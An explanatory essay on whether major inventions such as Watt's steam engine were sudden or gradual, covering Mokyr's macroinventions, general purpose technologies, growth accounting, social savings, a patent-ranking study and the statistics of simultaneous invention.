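# Macroinventions, general purpose technologies and gradualism in economic history

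## What do economic historians disagree about when they call an invention sudden?

Economic historians study where technologies such as the steam engine, the railway and the electric motor came from, how firms adopted them, and how much output grew as a result. They have long disagreed about how quickly these changes happened. Some think a new machine could set an economy on a different course within a generation. Gradualists think that technical and economic change comes mainly from many small steps and slow diffusion.

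The steam engine is the usual test case. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but British productivity growth stayed slow for decades. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) estimates that total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined inputs, grew by 0.29% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.37% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.71% from 1830 to 1860. At 0.37% a year, productivity takes almost two centuries to double. Steam also spread slowly. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), it matched water as a source of power only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower.

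These low growth figures are fairly recent. Charles Feinstein's older estimate for 1800–1830 was 1.45% a year, nearly four times as high, and it fit the picture of an economic "take-off" that Walt Rostow had made popular in 1960. The revisions came mostly from a better price index and a smaller weight for the cotton industry, which had grown much faster than other industries. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also finds slow growth, using wages and population instead of output. Its reasoning is that if wages hold up while the number of workers rises, productivity has probably risen. It finds no productivity growth in England before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860, which is still only about half a percent a year. The series does have a break around 1810, but the break would have been much larger if the paper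 had ignored the falling importance of land in production.

### The idea, the device and the economy

"Sudden" can describe the idea behind an invention, the performance of the device, or the effect on the economy, and how sudden Watt's engine was depends on which of these the word describes.

Watt's idea was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. No earlier working engine did this, so there is a fair case for calling the idea sudden. Watt's engine also cut coal use per horsepower by a factor of a little over two, but later engines cut it by a further factor of about six. Crafts reports that Thomas Newcomen's earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower and Watt's 12.5. High-pressure engines brought the figure down to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure brought it to 2 pounds in the early twentieth.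 The effect on the economy was slower still. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's largest boost to British productivity growth at about 80 years. The comparable lag for electricity in the United States, counting from the first commercial generating stations, was about 40 years.

Railways had almost the opposite history. Rails and steam engines were both familiar when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, so the idea was hardly sudden. Yet by 1855 British railway capital equalled 30% of a year's GDP. Other inventions were new in conception but never raised national output much. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, lists the mechanical clock, movable type, spectacles and iron-casting among medieval Europe's achievements, and finds it hard to argue that they had a large effect on GDP growth.

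These meanings are easy to confuse, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from scholars answering different questions about the same machine. Watt's idea could have been a large step even if steam added little to growth before 1830, so showing that the idea was new doesn't establish its effect on national income.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr supplied the standard terms for the first question, about ideas, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Nuvolari (2026) quotes his original definitions in *Innovation as economic history*. A macroinvention rests on a radically new idea "without a clear precedent" that appears "more or less ab nihilo" (almost from nothing). Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques".

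Neither definition mentions performance or economic importance, and Mokyr's examples can surprise readers who expect "macro" to mean "big". *Beyond the Margin*, a review of the book in Reason, gives the printing press and the gravity-driven clock as macroinventions, and the telephone and the light bulb as microinventions. The telephone changed daily life far more than most clocks did, but it counts as a microinvention because it came out of routine research and development.

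As Nuvolari explains it, Mokyr thinks that macroinventions owe a great deal to luck and respond only weakly to prices and profits, whereas microinventions are systematic and cumulative, respond to market signals, and account for much of the steady improvement in productivity. So Mokyr, the best-known defender of sudden ideas, is close to the gradualists on economic growth. He argues that the medieval inventions led to so little growth because their makers knew too little about why their techniques worked. He describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy", and in such a world the improvements that should follow a breakthrough come slowly and then stop.

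The phrase "without a clear precedent" in the definition leaves open how clear a precedent must be. A historian who searches hard enough will usually find somebody who tried something similar, and much of the dispute over ideas is about how much weight such forerunners deserve.

### General purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg approached the subject differently, asking in a 1995 paper on "engines of growth" why a few technologies seem to matter across a whole economy. They called these general purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses in many sectors and prompt further invention in those sectors. Their account relies mainly on the last property. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote them on the electric motor, which allowed engineers to design better factories as well as lowering energy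 bills. In their account, an advance in the general technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it, so invention in either the general technology or those industries gives the other more reason to invent.

Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw turned the idea into a checklist in 1998. On their criteria, a general purpose technology has

- wide scope for improvement and elaboration;
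- applicability across a broad range of uses;
- potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes;
- strong complementarities with existing or potential new technologies.

Breadth and variety are separate items. A door lock has breadth without variety, because it is in nearly every building but does only one job. "Complementarities" means that the technology makes other technologies more valuable, and they make it more valuable in turn.

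In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, the same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, expanded the list to six characteristics. They also insist on defining these technologies by their technical traits and leaving their effects on national output open. Early theoretical models predicted that a general purpose technology must bring a slowdown and then a surge in productivity. Later models do not, so a technology can qualify without a surge. One of the six characteristics is that the technology starts out crude. They write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it became one.

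That example also shows how far the concept is from Mokyr's. His test depends only on what came before an invention, so the result is settled when the invention appears, but it may take forty years to tell whether an invention is a general purpose technology, because that depends on its later effects. Some economic historians doubt that the general purpose category is useful at all, and David and Wright, who do use it, worry that it has come to include too many technologies.

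### Two ways to measure a contribution

To ask whether the economy changed quickly, one needs a way to attribute growth to a technology. Economic historians mostly use two.

Growth accounting starts from a simple description of production:

Y = A · Kᵅ · L¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and A is TFP. Dividing by labour and taking growth rates gives

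growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

Suppose output per worker grows by 2% a year, capital per worker grows by 3%, and capital earns a third of national income. Capital deepening, the rise in capital per worker, then contributes a third of 3%, or 1 percentage point. The remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes everything not measured separately, such as better use of existing resources, economies of scale and errors in the data. Crafts and Woltjer warn against treating it as a synonym for technological change.

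Growth accountants calculate a single technology's contribution to growth in output per worker by adding two terms. The first is the growth in capital per worker that contains the technology, multiplied by that capital's share of national income. The second is TFP growth in the industry that supplies the technology, multiplied by the industry's output relative to GDP. Suppose steam engines earn 1% of national income and engine capital per worker grows by 5% a year. The first term is then 0.05 percentage points. If the industry that supplies steam power has sales equal to 2% of GDP and its TFP grows by 3% a year, the second term is 0.06 points. Steam would then account for 0.11 points of annual growth in output per worker.

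The social saving is a more direct measure. Robert Fogel devised it in the early 1960s to value American railways, and it is the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought after the innovation

Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives a simple example in which a million people buy something for $8 instead of $10. The social saving is $2 million, which would be 1% of a national income of $200 million.

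The two methods share a core calculation. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts 2004) shows that the social saving, as a proportion of GDP, equals the proportional rise in the industry's TFP multiplied by the industry's share of GDP. In Leunig's example, the price falls from $10 to $8, so if wages and other input prices stay the same, each dollar of inputs produces 25% more. The industry's sales are now $8 million, or 4% of national income, so the social saving is 25% of 4%, or 1% of national income.

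Growth accounting and Fogel's method treat capital differently. Growth accountants credit railways with the return on the money invested in them. Fogel left that return out because investors could have earned a normal return on something else. He asked how much poorer the country would have been without railways, while growth accountants ask how much railways contributed to the growth that occurred. Growth accounting therefore gives a higher figure.

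Neither figure is neutral between sudden and gradual change. The social saving rests on the assumption that people would have bought just as much at the old price, and the error grows as the price fall gets larger. Leunig works through the case in which buyers spend the same total whatever the price. When the price falls by 10%, the true gain to consumers is 95% of the social saving. It is 69% when the price halves and only 26% when the price falls to a tenth. The measure thus works well for microinventions but overstates the gains from macroinventions that cut prices dramatically. A small social saving for a famous invention is therefore fairly good evidence that the gain was small.

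But there are errors in the other direction. Railways carried passengers faster than any coach had, so a formula that treats the railway as a cheaper coach misses part of what they gained. Crafts considers the most serious omissions to be new goods of this kind and spillovers, the productivity gains that a technology brings to users who do not pay for it. Growth accounting has the same two gaps, so switching to it would not remove them.

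### Why the share of the economy matters

Both calculations multiply a rate of improvement by a share of the economy, and in the early decades of a technology, a small share usually keeps the result small. Crafts and Woltjer give a weight of 1.7% for British steam engines in 1830. Even if TFP in steam power had grown by 10% a year, far above any recorded rate, that growth would have added only 0.17 percentage points to annual growth in the whole economy.

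In the same survey, TFP grew by 1.9% a year in British cotton textiles between 1780 and 1860, and by 5.0% a year in American electric utilities between 1899 and 1941. Yet cotton accounted for 26% of all British TFP growth in its period, and the utilities for only 5% of the American total. Part of the difference is that American productivity was growing faster overall, but most of it is that cotton made up a larger share of its economy. Even cotton's effect on overall growth was limited, because large sectors of the British economy, such as domestic service, hardly changed their methods.

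Economic growth can accelerate even while the technology improves at a constant pace. An industry with steady TFP growth of 10% a year adds 0.1 percentage points to national growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, and 1 point when it makes up 10%. A chart of national productivity would show growth accelerating as the industry's share rose.

A large share alone, however, is weak evidence that an invention mattered. Fogel pointed out that if railways had been perfect substitutes for canals and only slightly cheaper, they would have carried nearly all the traffic but been worth almost nothing to the country. The benefit depends on the share multiplied by the cost saving, so both have to be large.

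### Levels and growth rates

An innovation can raise the level of output once or raise the growth rate of output from then on. This distinction affects how to read nearly every number in this literature.

Suppose output per worker grows by 1% a year in two economies. In the first, an invention raises output per worker to 10% above its previous trend over fifty years, adding about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and then adds nothing further. In the second, an invention permanently raises the growth rate from 1% to 1.2%. After fifty years both economies are about 10% ahead of where they would have been, and a historian with only those fifty years of data could not tell them apart. After two hundred years the first economy is still 10% ahead and the second is almost 50% ahead.

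Social savings measure levels, so converting one into a contribution to growth means spreading it over the years in which it accumulated. A large saving can therefore amount to little growth per year. Crafts estimates, for example, that by 1910 cheaper steam power was saving Britain 1.84% of GDP compared with the costs of 1870, which comes to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

Gradualists do not deny that the growth rate rose at some point. Mokyr demonstrates the rise by projecting later growth backwards. British income per head was about $4,100 in 1890, in 1990 prices, and grew by an average of 1.4% a year afterwards. If it had grown at that rate for the previous three centuries, income in 1590 would have been $61 a year, which is absurdly low. On Mokyr's figures, growth rose from 0.15–0.20% a year to a steady rate of about 1.5% or more, which was fully under way only after 1815.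 No single macroinvention explains such a change, because the gains from any one machine eventually run out and steady growth requires a continuing supply of improvements.

### Where the main authors stand

Mokyr holds that breakthroughs are partly accidents and that a culture of useful knowledge allowed Britain to build on them. Robert Allen argues instead that high wages and cheap energy made labour-saving machines profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere, though Nuvolari thinks the two explanations may prove complementary. Abbott Payson Usher, an earlier historian of mechanical invention, saw even celebrated inventions as the accumulation of many individual acts of insight. Nathan Rosenberg emphasised how engineers and users improve an invention after it appears.

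The remaining positions concern the economy. Nicholas Crafts concluded in *The contribution of new technology to economic growth* (2010) that "even really important new technologies have small initial effects on aggregate productivity". Paul David argues that the gains from electricity were long delayed largely because owners had little reason to scrap working factories built for water and steam power. Robert Gordon treats a cluster of great inventions from the late nineteenth century as central to the exceptional American growth that followed. Alexander Field places America's most technologically progressive years of the twentieth century in the 1930s, during the Great Depression.

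## Did the great inventions come from nowhere?

The heroic account of invention attributes the machines of the Industrial Revolution solely to the genius of a few men, crediting Watt with the steam engine and Richard Arkwright with the cotton mill. According to Invention & Technology's *Inventing The History Of Invention*, when Usher began writing about technology around 1920, most economic historians gave it little attention or attributed it to heroic inventors.

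The historian Christine MacLeod argues in *Heroes of Invention* (2007) that eighteenth-century Britons often suspected inventors of scheming to get other people's money, and that inventors became national heroes only in the nineteenth century, when Watt got a statue in Westminster Abbey. If she is right, an inventor's fame partly reflects what later generations wanted to celebrate.

Usher (1929), in *A History of Mechanical Inventions*, thought that famous inventors deserved their honour but relied on steps taken by many obscure people whom the heroic account leaves out. In his theory, which historians call cumulative synthesis, each invention combines existing elements in a new way, and a major machine results from a long series of such combinations.

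Between the wars, Usher was one of several American writers who reacted against the idea of genius. *The structure of invention* (2007) groups him with William Ogburn and S. C. Gilfillan, who also saw new technologies as combinations of old ones. Gilfillan's gradualism was stronger than Usher's. In his 1935 work on the history of ships, he treated an invention as an accumulation of small details with no clear beginning or end, and he gave individual inventors little weight. Writers of this school often pointed to multiple invention, in which several people independently invent the same thing.

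Usher did not go that far. Grantham (2006), in *How Economic Change Happens*, explains that he rejected two accounts of invention. He called the heroic one "transcendental", because it makes invention a kind of miracle. He called the other "mechanistic", because it assumes that inventions arrive automatically, in small steps, whenever society needs them. Neither explains how people invent things. Usher's later essay, *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (1955), also distinguished the novelty that skilled engineers produce in their normal work from the kind that depends on an act of insight. So the leading theorist of cumulative invention still believed in flashes of insight, but he thought that there were a great many of them and that each depended on what came before.

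### Usher's four steps

In the revised edition of 1954, Usher divided invention into four steps.

1. *Perceiving the problem.* Somebody notices that an existing method is unsatisfactory.
2. *Setting the stage.* The elements of a solution come together in front of a person who is thinking about the problem.
3. *The act of insight.* That person sees how the elements fit together.
4. *Critical revision.* The inventor and others turn the idea into something that works, which usually raises new problems and calls for further insights.

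The first step, noticing that existing tools are inadequate, is harder than it sounds. People ground grain with saddle stones and mortars until someone made a rotary mill in about the third century BC, and Usher wonders how many of them ever found the old tools inadequate.

The second step came from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with apes on Tenerife. Köhler put fruit outside a cage and a stick nearby. As Grantham describes it, an ape used the stick to get the fruit only when it could see both at once. Usher thought that human inventors also depended on how things happened to be arranged. His example was Thomas Edison, who was looking for a light-bulb filament when he absent-mindedly rolled some lampblack, left over from his telephone work, into a thread. If the arrangement is partly luck, an invention won't necessarily appear as soon as its ingredients exist.

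The evidence for this second step is thin. The Edison story comes from newspapers, and Usher concedes that many such accounts rest on memory or hearsay. His scheme is also loose enough to fit almost any invention in hindsight. This would be a flaw in a theory meant to predict inventions, but Usher thought nobody could predict them. He wanted historians to ask what problem an inventor was working on and which elements of the solution were already available, and they can answer both questions for the steam engine.

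### From Savery to Watt

The steam engine began with experiments on air. In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli, Blaise Pascal, Robert Boyle and others worked out that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that a vacuum can exist. Otto von Guericke then showed that the atmosphere could drive a piston into a cylinder from which he had pumped the air. These experiments showed that anyone who could make a vacuum cheaply would have a source of power.

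Thomas Savery's pump of 1698 used steam to make a vacuum. It filled a closed vessel with steam, then cooled it so that the steam condensed and water rose from below to fill the space. Fresh steam then pushed the water further up. Savery's new contribution was a practical use for condensing steam. The pump had no piston, and lifting water to any great height required steam pressure that strained the boilers of the time.

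Newcomen's engine of 1712 combined Savery's use of condensing steam with Guericke's piston. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, so the boiler needed hardly any pressure. The piston pulled one end of a rocking beam, and the other end worked a mine pump. Nearly every element had a precedent, including the seal around the piston, which Usher traces to earlier pumps. Yet he calls the engine "one of the most brilliant and original concepts" in the history of steam power. John Smeaton later improved the engine's proportions without changing how it worked.

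Watt's condenser is the best-documented case of all four steps. In 1763 the University of Glasgow asked him to repair its model of a Newcomen engine. He had already been studying heat, and his measurements showed that the engine wasted at least three-quarters of its heat, because the jet of cold water cooled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to warm it again. Few people knew that the engine was so wasteful, so Watt's first contribution was to find the problem. Grantham adds that Watt could not have framed the problem this way before about 1760, because until then nobody had an adequate way to measure quantities of heat.

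By then Watt had the engine, his knowledge of heat, and the air pump, which was familiar laboratory equipment, but the insight came two years later, on a Sunday walk. By his own account, he realised that steam would rush into any vacuum connected to the cylinder. If it condensed in a separate vessel, the cylinder could stay hot. He also thought of two ways to remove the water that would collect there, a long drainpipe and a pump. He recalled that he had not walked much further before "the whole thing was arranged in my mind".

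Critical revision then took Watt about ten years. Grantham thinks the effort would probably have failed without Matthew Boulton's skilled machinists and John Wilkinson's boring machine, which could cut a large cylinder accurately. Engineers in Cornwall and elsewhere continued this revision, improving steam engines long after Watt's patent expired.

On this evidence, the separate condenser was a new idea that came to Watt suddenly, but it concerned one part of a machine that mines had used for half a century. Usher writes that few great inventions are so plainly tied to their past. Whether Watt's invention had a "clear precedent", in Mokyr's phrase, depends on whether "invention" refers to the condenser or the engine.

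### Luck or high wages?

Usher's scheme does not explain why so many of these steps came together in eighteenth-century Britain. Mokyr and Allen have given the two best-known answers, and they disagree about whether economic conditions can explain a macroinvention at all.

Mokyr attributes macroinventions largely to luck. In *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation* (2008), he calls the saying that necessity is the mother of invention "both a platitude and a falsehood". Needs draw attention to certain problems but don't guarantee a solution, and rich societies that lack little still invent a great deal.

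*Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2010) sets out Allen's argument that having the ideas was easier than turning them into working machines. Development took years and was expensive, so it made sense only if enough firms would buy the result. British wages were high by international standards, while capital was cheap and coal very cheap. Machines that used capital and coal to save labour would therefore sell in Britain but not in France, so it paid to develop them in Britain. Later improvements saved all inputs alike, until the machines became worth using in low-wage countries too.

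Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, James Hargreaves's hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. He compares the wages a jenny saved with its cost. Around 1780 the annual return was 38% in England, 2.5% in France and −5.2% in India, and he assumes buyers wanted at least 15%.

Crafts's reworking of these figures weakens the argument. Jennies cost more in France. At the English price they would have been profitable even at French wages, and at the French price they would have been unprofitable even at English wages, so low wages did not keep the French from using them. The French return also rises to 18% if a jenny runs for half the day on 300 days a year, where Allen assumes 40% of the day on 250 days. On Allen's own wage data, the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built one. High wages may help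 explain why people adopted the jenny, but they can't explain why nobody invented it sooner. Allen accepts part of this, and allows that the supply of inventors may explain why the Industrial Revolution came in 1800 and not in 1400.

Mokyr made three objections of his own. Firms want to cut all their costs, whichever input is expensive. Few patentees seem to have been trying to save labour, since in MacLeod's study of eighteenth-century patents the share was only 21% even at the end of the century. And prices may influence which inventions people attempt without making them any more inventive. The last objection is open to doubt, because Crafts points out that in modern growth theory scarce labour can speed up innovation as well as steer it, if new machines take over tasks that workers used to do.

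The location of English industry is also a problem for Allen's high-wage argument. Nuvolari cites work by Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, who found that industry often took off in English counties where wages were fairly low but skilled mechanics were plentiful. Other historians doubt that British wages were as high as Allen says.

Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment, the spread of systematic experiment and of easy access to practical knowledge. Nuvolari, who reviewed Mokyr's work after Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, points out that its model figure is Smeaton, who tested scale models of waterwheels to find which worked best, often without knowing why. In this theory, Britain was unusually good at improving existing ideas, so it did not need more than its share of lucky ones.

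Allen tested this theory on 79 inventors and found that only about half had links with Enlightenment science. Such links were common among steam engineers but rare among inventors in textiles and metals, industries that mattered more to the economy. But as Crafts notes, a sample of well-known inventors is at best a partial test of a theory about anonymous craftsmen.

Crafts also noticed that Mokyr and Allen use the word "macroinvention" differently. An invention can be divided into three phases: an idea, costly development, and gradual improvement. Mokyr calls only the idea a macroinvention, while Allen includes the development. Allen says that macroinventions respond to prices and Mokyr says that they don't, but they can both be right because only Allen's definition includes the most expensive phase. Crafts suggests that the two explanations may prove complementary. The remaining dispute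 is whether incentives or know-how did more to get ideas through development, and the case of the jenny suggests that incentives were not enough.

### A test with 13,070 patents

Most of this argument relies on a few famous machines. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tried to test it on all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They first had to decide which of these were macroinventions, and for that they scored every patent in three ways:

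- how often the technical and legal literature of the time mentioned it, according to an index that the Patent Office published in 1862;
- how many of ten modern reference books on the history of technology list it;
- how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar sources include its inventor.

They adjusted each score for decade and industry, since some decades and industries attract more writing than others. They then used a statistical model to extract the factor common to the three scores and ranked the patents by it, with Watt's condenser ranking first. They treated the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions.

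The modern sources correct some odd judgements in the literature of the time. John Kay's flying shuttle, a major advance in weaving, appears only once in that literature, while Jonathan Hulls's steamboat, which probably never had a trial, appears nine times. All ten modern books list the shuttle and none lists the steamboat. The combined ranking also agrees with outside evidence. Patents that owners fought over in court or paid to extend tend to rank high, and perpetual-motion machines tend to rank low.

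But two of the three scores come from people judging in hindsight. These two correlate much more strongly with each other (0.30) than either does with the literature of the time (about 0.07), so they probably influence the ranking most. If MacLeod is right about how inventors became heroes, the ranking partly measures fame. The biographical sources also include Allen's list of inventors and one that Mokyr helped to compile, so the ranking is not fully independent of the two men whose theories it is used to test.

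A more basic difficulty is that Mokyr defines a macroinvention by its novelty, while the ranking measures prominence. The two overlap somewhat. The word "new" appears in the titles of 23% of the top patents and about 10% of the rest, and the top group includes John Barber's gas turbine, a radical idea that had no economic effect at the time. Still, the top-ranked patent is the one Usher chose to show how much an invention depends on what came before it.

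Many inventions were also never patented, so they are missing from patent records. One example is Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, which became one of the main machines of the cotton industry. Nuvolari and colleagues think major inventions are less likely to be missing. They cite estimates that 60 to 80% of notable British inventors took out patents, while about 11% of inventions in general were patented.

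This is how the top patents compare with the others:

| | Top 0.5% of patents | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1700–1850 total granted by 1800 | over half | 16% of the remaining patents |
| Machines | about half | just over 20% of the remaining patents |
| Labour-saving in effect, before 1800 | 38% | 15% of all patents |
| Stated aim of saving capital or materials, before 1800 | 9% | 31% of all patents |

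Nuvolari and colleagues tested the role of luck by examining the timing of inventions. If macroinventions arrive independently and at random, the number per year should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If one invention leads to others, or if good years for business bring many at once, inventions will bunch together in certain years and the variance will exceed the mean. They found significant bunching among microinventions but none among macroinventions. The number of microinventions also rose and fell with GDP, while the number of macroinventions did not. They conclude that chance played a large part in the major breakthroughs, as Mokyr had said.

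This is weaker support than it appears. In the model, the variance is μ(1 + αμ), where μ is the average number of inventions per year and α measures how strongly they bunch. Microinventions averaged about 86 a year with an α of about 0.06, so their variance was about six times what chance would produce. Macroinventions averaged 0.43 a year. With the same α, their variance would be less than 3% above the chance level, too small a difference to detect in 151 years of data. The test would probably have found no bunching among macroinventions even if they bunched as strongly as microinventions.

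The rate of macroinvention also rose, from about one every forty years around 1700 to about three every four years soon after 1800, according to the curve that best fits the data. Luck may explain the year a breakthrough came, but it doesn't explain why breakthroughs became so much more common.

The result on labour gives Allen some support. Of the top patents from before 1800, 38% covered inventions that in practice saved labour, against 15% of all patents, mostly because so many of the top patents were for machines. The comparison relies on only 34 top patents from that century and on the historians' judgement of what each invention did. Only one of the 34 patentees gave saving labour as an aim, though inventors had reason to keep quiet about it when workers feared for their jobs. Nuvolari and colleagues also point out that none of this shows that high wages were the reason for building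 the machines.

The patents don't support Allen's suggestion that macroinventions also tend to come from outsiders, who are less attached to a trade's usual methods. Patentees whose occupation was unrelated to their invention were no more likely than others to reach the top group. Engineers had about three times the odds of other patentees in the same industry and decade. The measure of outsiders is rough because it leaves out patentees who gave their occupation only as "gentleman" or "esquire", but the result for engineers fits the case of Watt, whose idea needed a decade of skilled mechanical work.

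Nuvolari and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Crafts's. They suggest that prices influenced where inventors looked, that luck affected who found something, and that the search often required engineering skill to succeed. The patents are consistent with this, although the evidence is stronger for skill than for luck.

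## Does simultaneous invention show that breakthroughs were due?

Several people have often made the same invention at about the same time, which is hard to explain if breakthroughs are due to luck. In 1922 Ogburn and another sociologist, Dorothy Thomas, published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had apparently made independently. Most came from science, such as the calculus and natural selection, but the list also included the telegraph, the telephone and the steamboat. They thought an invention becomes more or less inevitable once its ingredients exist. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their comment on the electric railway, which six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

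The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that discoveries made by only one person need a special explanation. He thought other people were usually working toward the same result and stopped when they heard the news. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton pointed to how much scientists worry about priority, which suggests that they expect rivals to be close behind.

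Merton's better evidence came from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists could not have heard of these discoveries and stopped their own work, and they later made the same ones. But Merton's general claim is hard to refute, because he can count any discovery made by one person as a multiple discovery that was cut short when others heard of it. He also limited the claim, calling discoveries "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem (Merton 1963, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*).

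The argument from multiples to timing has four steps:

1. Several people made the same invention independently.
2. If one of them had died young, another would still have made it.
3. The gap between them shows roughly how long the world would have waited.
4. The gap is usually short, so the date depended mainly on what the inventors had in common, which was the available knowledge and parts.

### How alike were the rival inventions?

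The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many supposed duplicate inventions had little in common except a name. His objection fits some cases better than others.

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the United States Patent Office on the same day in 1876. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley describes their inventions as different, with Gray's better in some ways, though both combined a transmitter, a varying electric current and a receiver. Bell didn't get his to work until the following month. The gap between rivals depends on what counts as a telephone. Bell and Gray were hours apart if a telephone has to send speech by a current that varies with the voice. But if the definition includes the device Philipp Reis built in 1860, which turned sound into electrical signals, the telephone came sixteen years earlier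 and there was nothing special about 1876.

The electric lamp fits the pattern of simultaneous invention less closely. Ogburn and Thomas's entry for it lists two claims, from 1838 and 1846, more than thirty years before anyone sold a practical lamp, and omits both Edison and his English rival Joseph Swan. By the 1870s many people in several countries were working on the problem. Lemley thinks Edison's main contribution was a bamboo filament that worked better than the carbonised paper of two American rivals, William Sawyer and Albon Man. That leaves out the electrical design. Edison wanted a thin filament with high resistance, which let a power station supply many lamps through affordable copper wires. Swan's early lamps had thicker carbon rods with low resistance, which made them much less suited to a city network.

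The jet engine is a closer match, because Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed it independently in the 1930s, on the same principles. A German jet aircraft first flew in 1939 and a British one in 1941, so without von Ohain the first jet flight might have come about two years later.

In a 2012 Michigan Law Review article, Lemley reviewed fifteen famous technologies, from the steam engine to polypropylene. He concluded that nearly all of them came from several inventors at about the same time, from a series of small improvements, or from both. This conclusion is easy to satisfy because either pattern is enough. On Watt, for instance, he cites a historian who found a very similar patent and people experimenting along similar lines, but he names nobody else who had a separate condenser. *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011),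 by John Howells and Ron Katznelson, disputes his facts on Watt, Edison and the Wright brothers. *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally* (2016), a post on the patent blog IPBiz, repeats Schmookler's objection that inventors working at the same time did not have the same invention.

*Lemley Responds* (Lemley 2011) describes inventors as "both building on and racing against each other". If Lemley is right about the racing, the time between two rivals' inventions understates how long the second inventor would have taken alone. Gray might have worked more slowly if nobody else had been trying to build a telephone.

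### What chance alone would produce

Even when rivals did make the same thing, the invention need not have been inevitable. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made this point in 1963 by comparing inventors to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. By chance, several people will reach for some apples and nobody will reach for others. The psychologist Dean Simonton developed the argument in papers from 1978 and 1979, using the Poisson distribution.

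Suppose that 1,000 inventions are within reach during some period, and that each attracts an average of one successful inventor, independently and at random. The share of inventions with exactly k inventors is then

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the average number of inventors per invention, in this case 1. The table compares the result with the multiples that Merton had collected, as Price tabulated them.

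| Independent inventors | Expected number out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not known |
| 1 | 368 | not known |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

In this example, people make 632 of the 1,000 possible inventions, and 264 of those, or 42%, are multiples. But the other 368 that they make have only one inventor each, and would not have appeared in the period without that person. Nobody makes the remaining 368 of the 1,000.

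For inventions to be close to inevitable, the average number of successful inventors per invention would have to be much higher. If it were five, people would miss only about 7 inventions in 1,000, but there would also be more triples than pairs. In Merton's collection, pairs outnumber triples by more than three to one. Historians may have overlooked some obscure third inventors, which would put the true average above one, but only a great many such omissions would bring it near five. The model fits the largest groups badly, predicting about 4 cases with five or more inventors where Merton had 14, probably because some problems attracted far more people than others.

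The model also does not specify what determines the average. Nobody could have built an electromagnetic telegraph before 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current can move a magnet. Until then the expected number of inventors was zero, and afterwards it rose. Simonton's chance and Ogburn's ripe conditions are therefore compatible, because knowledge and parts can determine when an invention becomes possible while chance determines who makes it and how soon.

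### How long would the world have waited?

Lists of multiples leave out inventions that nobody duplicated, so they don't measure how common duplication is. In *How common is independent discovery*, the economist Matt Clancy collected studies of whole fields instead of famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent officials decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, while inventors filed millions of successful applications. That undercounts rivals, since an inventor who learns of an earlier patent has little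 reason to apply.

These rates give a rough estimate of how long it would take somebody else to publish an idea. Clancy calculates that if the chance is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish the idea within twenty years. At 2.5% a year, half of all such ideas would still be unpublished after 27 years. But important problems attract more people. At 10% a year, an illustrative figure that Clancy suggests for an important paper, only 12% of ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years, and half would be published in under seven.

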